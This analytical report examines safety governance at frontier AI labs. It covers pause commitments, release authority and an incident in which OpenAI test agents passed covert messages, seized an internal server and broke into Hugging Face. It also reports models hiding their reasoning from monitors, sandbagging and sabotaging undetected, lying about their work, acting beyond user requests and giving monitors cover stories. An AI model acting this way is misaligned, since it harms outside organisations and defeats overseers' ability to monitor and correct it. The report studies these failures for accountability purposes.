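Security teams find it harder to justify their work than safety testers do, because security controls slow everyone down every day. If 500 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to access requests, extra logins and blocked downloads, together they lose 125 hours a day, roughly the full working time of 16 people. The researchers notice these delays, but they don't see the thefts that the controls prevent, just as they don't see the accidents that safety testing prevents.

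In August 2026, OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of how tighter security had set back its research. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined the affected work case by case. New rules required stronger sandboxes, tighter network controls and fewer permanent access rights. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". By 18 August, a significant amount of work on Astra was still waiting for the move to more secure systems, and the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

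Safety researchers use the same systems, so a security team can delay their work. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. That is the right order, and it has a small commercial cost because product research has to wait longer.

A company that accepts such delays can't count on its rivals to do the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but OpenAI's researchers were losing time relative to their competitors.

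In an earlier change, Anthropic narrowed the scope of ASL-3, a stricter security standard, in May 2025, about a week before applying it to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic still had to protect the model's weights from theft by employees with no access to the systems that process them, but no longer from theft by employees who had such access or could request it. Anthropic said the latter group was a more sophisticated threat, which it placed outside the scope of ASL-3, and committed to stronger protection as it prepared for the next level.

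The distinction makes sense, because stopping a trusted insider is much harder than stopping a stranger. But it also left some of the people best placed to steal the weights outside the standard. Controls strict enough to stop them would fall mainly on researchers who work with the models all day, so the narrower standard was probably much easier to work under. That is an inference about the change's effect; Anthropic's stated reason concerned the kind of threat. Still, changing a standard a week before having to meet it invites suspicion, some of which the company could have avoided by making the change months earlier.

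### Research that pays off within 18 months

A team can have enough staff and computing power but still lack the years it needs to answer a difficult question. Anthropic's interpretability team spent most of its history on a very long project to break neural networks into understandable pieces and explain how those pieces produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

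Lindsey's reasons are technical. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Safety staff often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what was happening inside the models when they did so.

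One newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), shows why the team expects quick results. It uses two copies of a model. The first turns the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at a given moment into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

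Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. Testers need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. However, training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward a truthful description, so a plausible sentence can still mislead the reader. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

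Nothing public suggests that commercial pressure caused the change. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change by December 2025, when Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Two rival teams reached much the same conclusion a year apart, which makes it more likely that the original project was harder than they had hoped. But both teams work for companies in a hurry, so their agreement can't completely rule out a shared preference for fast results.

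The change leaves fewer people at these two companies working towards a full explanation of a model, which may be the only way to be confident that it has no hidden goal. If the translation tools fail on more capable models, Anthropic may wish it had kept more people on the slower project. Academic researchers can continue some of that work on models whose weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for several of these. But academics can't study the internals of Claude or Gemini unless the companies give them access.

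## Who can stop a release or a training run

Suppose a safety team had enough time, computing power and access to test a new model, and found that it will help strangers break into hospital computers. The company plans to launch the model on Thursday. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on who can recommend a delay, who can block the launch, who can override a block, and who can rewrite the rule that requires a safety decision.

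These four powers are worth distinguishing because one can cancel another. A team that can block a launch has little power if an executive can quickly overrule it. Even an executive who can't overrule the team may be able to go ahead by changing the rule that blocks the launch.

### Four powers at three companies

The table sorts the companies' arrangements by power.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
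|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report, and colleagues who criticise the draft | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Block a release | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Override | Chief executive can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse the chief executive | Not public, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions | Not public |
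| Rewrite the rule | Chief executive or a designated person, after advice from the group | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | Not public |

Under these public rules, no safety team can block a release by itself. OpenAI's framework forbids a release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on whether the safeguards meet that standard. The group was already advisory in the framework's first version, from December 2023. A Preparedness team reported to it, so a tester's finding had to get through two rounds of advice before it reached anyone who could act on it.

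Anthropic gives the decision to two people, which suggests that either could refuse. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, co-founded the company, so he is much harder to sideline than an ordinary safety manager, but he also has a very large financial stake in it.

There is a decent case for leaving the final decision with the chief executive. If a launch goes badly, a chief executive who approved it can't blame a committee. If the safety team had an absolute veto, the company might also start appointing people who would never use it. But outsiders can hold the chief executive responsible only if they learn what the advice was, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it.

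### Stopping a run in progress

OpenAI's staff have more power over models in training than over launches. In the monitoring system OpenAI described on 18 August 2026, small detectors check the model's internal activity with every word or word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

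The default is to stop a training run when in doubt, so an engineer on call at night doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or find an executive who agrees. In principle, doubt should also delay a launch, but that judgement is much vaguer and people are waiting for the product.

The August procedure was still slow for software. OpenAI aimed to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so an agent might carry on for an hour before anyone stopped it. By November the company had faster methods, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

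The power to restart a run matters as much as the power to stop it. OpenAI did not explain in its August post who can restart one, or whether the team that raised the alarm has to agree.

### A promise its author can change

A company gives up very little when it promises to pause. It gains goodwill from regulators, journalists and job candidates immediately, while the danger may be years away. The promise becomes hard to keep if a test shows that a model is dangerous just as a rival is about to launch. By then the company has already benefited from the goodwill, and it can usually rewrite its own rule.

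Economists call this time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and says it won't build flood defences there. People build anyway, because they can foresee that the government will want to protect them once the houses are there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has promised to pause if a test confirms a danger. A pause would cost it $2 billion, and it sees a 5% chance of ever having to pause. The promise then has an expected cost of $100 million, and a reputation for safety could easily be worth more than that. But if weakening the promise later would cost $200 million in bad publicity, the company gains by weakening it once the chance of having to pause rises above 10%. One would therefore expect companies to weaken their promises when a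 danger starts to look likely, but before a test confirms it.

Even an honest company might amend its rules as its models approach a danger, because that is when it learns most about the danger and may discover that a rule it wrote years earlier makes no sense. The timing of an amendment is therefore weak evidence of motive. It is more useful to look at whether the new rule requires less of the company, and whether the company accepts a real loss when a rule applies.

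### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, when it expected that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version dropped the medium level and allowed the release of models with High abilities if the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI described this as streamlining the levels into two clear thresholds with specific commitments. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much more a matter of opinion than whether the risk is "medium" on a published scale.

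Under the new framework, OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

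The reasoning works for some dangers. If criminals can already get expert hacking help from a careless company's model, strict rules at OpenAI will mostly send them to that model. The reasoning is weak for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since a rival's disobedient agent doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any safer. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the condition about overall risk should rule out those where the reasoning is weak if OpenAI applies it honestly.

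Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival is also a modest standard, because the least careful company sets it. If that company has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the standard.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already create whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This provision has attracted less attention than the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release, but it may matter more. A rival's careless release can make an ordinary launch at OpenAI look more acceptable without anyone invoking that clause, and OpenAI then has no duty to announce the rival's influence on the decision.

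Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a looser version of the same idea, warning that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development unilaterally. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the new policy commits the company to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

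Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) points out that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, as OpenAI did within hours in the more recent Pentagon dispute.

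The argument is much weaker for short pauses. After its two-week pause, OpenAI released Astra in September and said that it surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The pause evidently didn't ruin the company. A year-long pause might have, and some problems that would justify a pause could easily take a year to solve.

Every company can also make this argument, seeing itself as careful and its rivals as reckless. If they all do, none of them will ever stop, even if all of them would prefer to. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. OpenAI uses a version of the argument but draws a different conclusion. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company's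 position is that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, so all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass agreed limits. The proposal does not set the exact limit.

Critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement made public on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI's most serious risks, organised the statement. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November, the center counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers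 and some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

People with such different views can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause, so the long list of names doesn't show shared support for pausing. But the charge of inconsistency is fair. Anthropic got credit for the promise for years, then dropped it, apparently without ever having paused under it. That is close to what the commitment problem predicts. Dropping the promise doesn't show that Anthropic's reasons were insincere, or that its models are more dangerous than other companies'.

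By the summer, OpenAI's written rule was stricter than Anthropic's, and the two companies behaved accordingly. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

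### What the rules required for Astra

OpenAI's warning on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities was the first real test of its promise to stop. The table compares the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework* with what the company did.

| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Said on 18 August that it would change the framework, 11 days after the warning, and released Astra under the old version |
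| Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level | Paused Astra work that didn't meet its new controls, and let other work continue |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted saved copies of the model, and monitored every use of Astra with tools |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Trained Astra to refuse more attacks, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities |

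OpenAI had known for more than a year that it had no standard for Critical models, because the framework required it to halt until it had written one. It eventually wrote the standard in a hurry, while a model was on hold.

OpenAI's posts confirm the training pause, but it was narrower than a company-wide stop by their account. The 18 August post describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The 1 September post describes a pause in "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, after which smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra paused for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. A few small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

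The company also gave a reason for the two-week pause that had little to do with the framework. It stopped training to secure its systems after the accidental Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had no part. The rule about Critical models therefore explains the restrictions of 7 August better than it explains the pause, which may have had more to do with the attack than with the company's written promise.

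Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, when the company could not rule out the Critical level, continuing any Astra development was hard to reconcile with a promise to halt. If it began with the formal rating, OpenAI had already introduced its new requirements, so it no longer had a reason to halt. The second reading is legally coherent, but it lets a company avoid the halt by finishing its new rules before its assessment.

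OpenAI used "we" throughout its posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. It did not mention the Safety Advisory Group's advice or name the person who approved the release, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, testers built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

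The company nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had to cover both attackers misusing Astra and Astra attacking someone without being asked.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of them in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also screens conversations and treats suspicious accounts more strictly.

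OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own in scenarios modelled on the Hugging Face attack, giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security systems to cheat. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

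The same document contains the best argument against the release. One of OpenAI's safeguards was monitoring Astra's written reasoning, but Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

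Where a highly capable model can undermine its safeguards, the framework suggests requiring a safety argument that still holds if the model tries to do so. OpenAI answered that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions. This answer is reasonable if the behaviour tests are right, but the monitors were supposed to help in case those tests were wrong. A model that can hide its reasoning might also behave well only because it has recognised a test.

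OpenAI limited the release in ways that reduced the danger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The release came 27 days after the first warning. That is a meaningful delay for a company in a race, but very little time to invent a standard for a new level of danger, build the safeguards and check that they work.

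### Models that companies held back

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. It had been due in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

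This is the clearest public case of safety findings stopping a planned release. It suggests that OpenAI's safety staff kept some influence after they were reorganised, since their tests evidently found something and the company acted on it. It is not known who made the decision or whether anyone argued for launching.

Commercial interest also favoured cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, at least in part. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Customers would not want to leave a model alone if it lied about its work. OpenAI also had other models to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was still new and two more had come out the week before. It would be harder to stop the release of a model that was honest and popular but slightly too capable in biology to be safe.

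In 2025, OpenAI twice delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish, the second time indefinitely and citing safety. Delaying made particular sense because nobody can recall published weights. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had unveiled a very large model just hours before OpenAI announced the indefinite delay, which should have increased the pressure to launch. But Altman had explained the first delay by hinting at an "unexpected and quite amazing" development, so safety may not have been the only reason for waiting. OpenAI published the weights that August.

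### Models that never reach the gate

A rule about public release does not control a model that a company keeps for internal use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, long tasks and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" in many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests in normal research.

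Internal models can do harm without ever being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and computers that no customer would get, and if it helps produce training data, it can pass its faults on to later models.

OpenAI's framework has covered significant internal agents since 2025, and a model with High hacking abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. With Astra, the company added an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. This test can block a model much earlier than a launch gate can, but it probably has less support inside the company because it inconveniences the researchers themselves.

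Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies described these worries. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given a false "cover story" to satisfy monitors.

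Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and release only products built with them. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits above safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It said it had, for example, delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

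The two dozen anonymous sources are a small part of two large workforces, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Mills doesn't name a model that executives released over staff objections. But the sources' account of models that hide their reasoning fits what OpenAI itself published about Astra, which makes that account more credible.

Anthropic's reply is right about internal use, and it also shows the weakness of its February decision. "May slow down" lets Anthropic decide each time whether to do so. That decision will be especially hard for internal models, because they speed up the research Anthropic is counting on to keep up with its rivals. Stopping sales of a model loses revenue, but ending its internal use also delays work on the next model.

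## How warnings travel inside a company

An executive with the power to stop a test can respond to a problem only after hearing about it. Someone first has to notice a warning sign, judge that it matters and tell the executive, who then has to act.

A warning that has to pass through several fairly reliable steps can still fail often. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of working, a warning leads to action only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A perfect monitoring tool would raise the first step to 100% but the total only to 51%. Sending three separate warnings helps more, raising the chance that at least one leads to action to about 79% if they fail independently. In a real company they often don't, because the same busy people receive all three and misread them in the same way.

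### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because rubber seals had failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against it. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and the most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about it.

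The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had first found gas damage on a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for such damage, so they investigated, concluded that the joint was still safe enough, and kept flying. Later flights damaged more seals, but the shuttles kept returning safely. Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as ordinary because nothing bad has followed yet. It stops a warning at the point where someone has to judge whether the sign matters, because people still see the damage but no longer find it alarming.

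Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way divided work keeps danger signs from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists know their own part of the system, and the managers above them read summaries that get shorter at every level, so warnings usually don't reach the person with authority. Structural secrecy can also make a sign harder to judge, since one odd event looks harmless to someone who doesn't know there have been others.

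Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Schedule pressure influenced the decision less directly, by shaping over the years what everyone regarded as enough evidence to delay a flight.

### What one team saw in May

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, shows that the company had several warnings.

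| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents on an internal server | OpenAI names no one |
| About 26 May | An agent used the messages, and agents went online without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff |
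| 5–6 July | Responders investigated an outage, found that someone had gained full control of the server, and repaired it | Leaders of the response, who did not know about the messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI does not say who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No one |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack | Security staff, then senior executives |

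The first message came from an agent that couldn't find a file it needed. It wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This hardly looked like the start of an attack, and a researcher who came across it might have found it funny. Going online without permission was a clearer warning, because it broke a restriction OpenAI had set.

OpenAI has not identified the team that saw this behaviour in late May or explained whom it told. It is also unclear whether the team could have stopped the work on its own. Stopping would probably have caused little disruption, because the messages came from training runs for research models that OpenAI did not plan to release. An investigation would have taken some of the researchers' time without directly delaying a product.

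### The test that continued in June

On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They discovered that agents were using a server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop, and OpenAI's report does not explain why.

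It is unclear who decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the on-call staff "determined" that it could, whereas OpenAI uses the word "advised". If they only gave advice, someone else made the decision, so at least one more person knew about the alert.

A plausible innocent explanation is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so a responder who traces suspicious traffic to such a test may think the test fully explains it. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

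Normalisation of deviance may also have contributed. OpenAI had long known that models cheat on their tasks to earn rewards, and had fixed most of the cases it found, so staff could have seen agents swapping tips as one more case. But normalisation happens gradually, and OpenAI has published only a few sightings, with no record of how staff interpreted them.

OpenAI had put safety and security under different executives in March, which might explain why the May observation didn't reach the security leaders. The split is a weaker explanation for what happened after the June security alert. Staff answering that alert knew about the messages, but eight days later the leaders of another security response did not.

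Stopping the test would have caused little disruption compared with what followed. When OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests for repairs in July, they resumed within about two days. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks. If a day of testing and a day of training were equally valuable, a two-day stop in June would have been worthwhile if it had more than a one in seven chance of preventing the later pause. The true threshold was lower, because a day of training the best models is probably worth much more than a day of testing, and the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face.

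On-call staff can't treat every alert as serious. If only one alert in 20 is, stopping for two days after each one would take 40 days from testing to avoid a 14-day pause. Pausing for an hour to call an alignment researcher makes more sense. That would take 20 hours over the same 20 alerts, and the researcher might have recognised what the agents were doing.

### The repair in July

The agents used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. Their investigation showed that the agents were responsible, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

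The best evidence of structural secrecy in the case is OpenAI's confirmation that some employees knew about the message board while the leaders of the response did not. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Zeff reports that it is still unclear why the employees who knew apparently didn't tell Stuckey and other security executives. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old server's storage, so the messages were probably still available, but someone had to know they were worth reading.

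The missing information explains only part of the mistake. Even without the messages, the leaders knew that agents in a test had taken over an internal server. Their repairs did not account for agents that would look for another way through. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were online again.

At this point OpenAI could have stopped the work more easily than in May or June, because the server was already down, the tests were interrupted, and senior people were involved. Waiting longer would have meant losing more days of testing. A less disruptive choice was to restart the tests with close monitoring, which would have taken some extra computing power. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked in Zeff's article why OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the tests if it had signs that agents were attacking the server.

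### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion, a security tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity involving the credentials of its internal server. The agents had by then turned to OpenAI's own systems, in activity that the company says did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered the attack only by investigating this later activity. Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI as the source anyway, because the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

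From that point the company acted quickly. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, and announced this publicly the next day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage. Nobody needed much persuading by then, because an outside company had been hurt and an executive who kept the tests running would have had to defend that choice in public.

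### Did pressure to deliver play a part?

OpenAI has published what its staff did on the important dates but very little about why they did it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, says that the technical report contains essentially no employee reasoning. No public document shows that a manager told the on-call staff to keep the June test running, or that a deadline led anyone to restart the tests in July.

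The idea that delivery pressure mattered is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. OpenAI was training and releasing models faster than before, and its research chief had told staff in July that this made safety harder to coordinate. GPT-5.6 came out that month, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The restart after two days could mean that the company was in a hurry, but it could also mean that engineers sincerely believed they had fixed a bug.

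The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nothing public suggests that stopping its tests would have delayed a launch. On-call staff therefore had little obvious commercial reason to let the tests continue, which gives grounds to doubt that commercial pressure influenced them.

Pressure could still have shaped routines long before the alert, as Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. If staff had also got used to keeping tests running unless someone proved a danger, they could have made a bad decision without thinking about a product. This seems more likely than a direct order, but there is just as little evidence for it.

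Better records could show which explanation is right. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep agents' activity logs and details of the AI system and its tools for investigators. Those records help explain an agent's behaviour, but to explain why people let the agent continue, an investigator would also need the responders' notes, the on-call instructions from June and the name of whoever approved the July restart. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

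Outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour, but METR (2026) states that OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope. More may come out through the courts or state governments. Zeff reports that attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### "Could have" and "should have"

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post on the same day, it went further and admitted a mistake, writing that the signals "should have" done so and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

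Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A note about a missing file seems sinister only to someone who knows what happened two months later. Stuckey made a similar point about early July, when his investigators had a very different theory of what was going on.

Some of the signs, however, were clear without hindsight. OpenAI had restricted internet access, so an agent that went online in May had already broken a rule. So had the agents that took control of a server in late June, a takeover that responders discovered on 5 July. Staff could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from either event, but they could tell from both that their controls had failed.

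### New rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI's planned changes to its incident response address several of these failures. The company is adding rules for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The rules will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and how urgently they must do so. They will also define which teams must respond and who can pause the work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

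If such a rule had existed in May, the team that saw the messages would not have had to guess whether they mattered. If OpenAI's later rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt had been in force in June, it should have stopped the test, provided the system had rated the alert as severe. In July, someone with clear responsibility would have had to approve the restart.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and end a test automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert. Several of these plans were unfinished when it described them in August.

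According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous. For its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident. If the monitors it now runs benefited from that work, they had an advantage that they won't have in future incidents, which OpenAI expects may look different.

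### Anthropic's unnoticed incidents

In one case at Anthropic, nobody raised a warning because nobody had noticed the problem. Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests in an environment built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic thought the environment was cut off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Splitting the work between two companies probably contributed, since neither had checked the connection carefully enough.

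According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. It found worrying transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

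Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts after the tests. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. The company hasn't published the size of its samples. Even if a sample had included one of these runs, a human or automated reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

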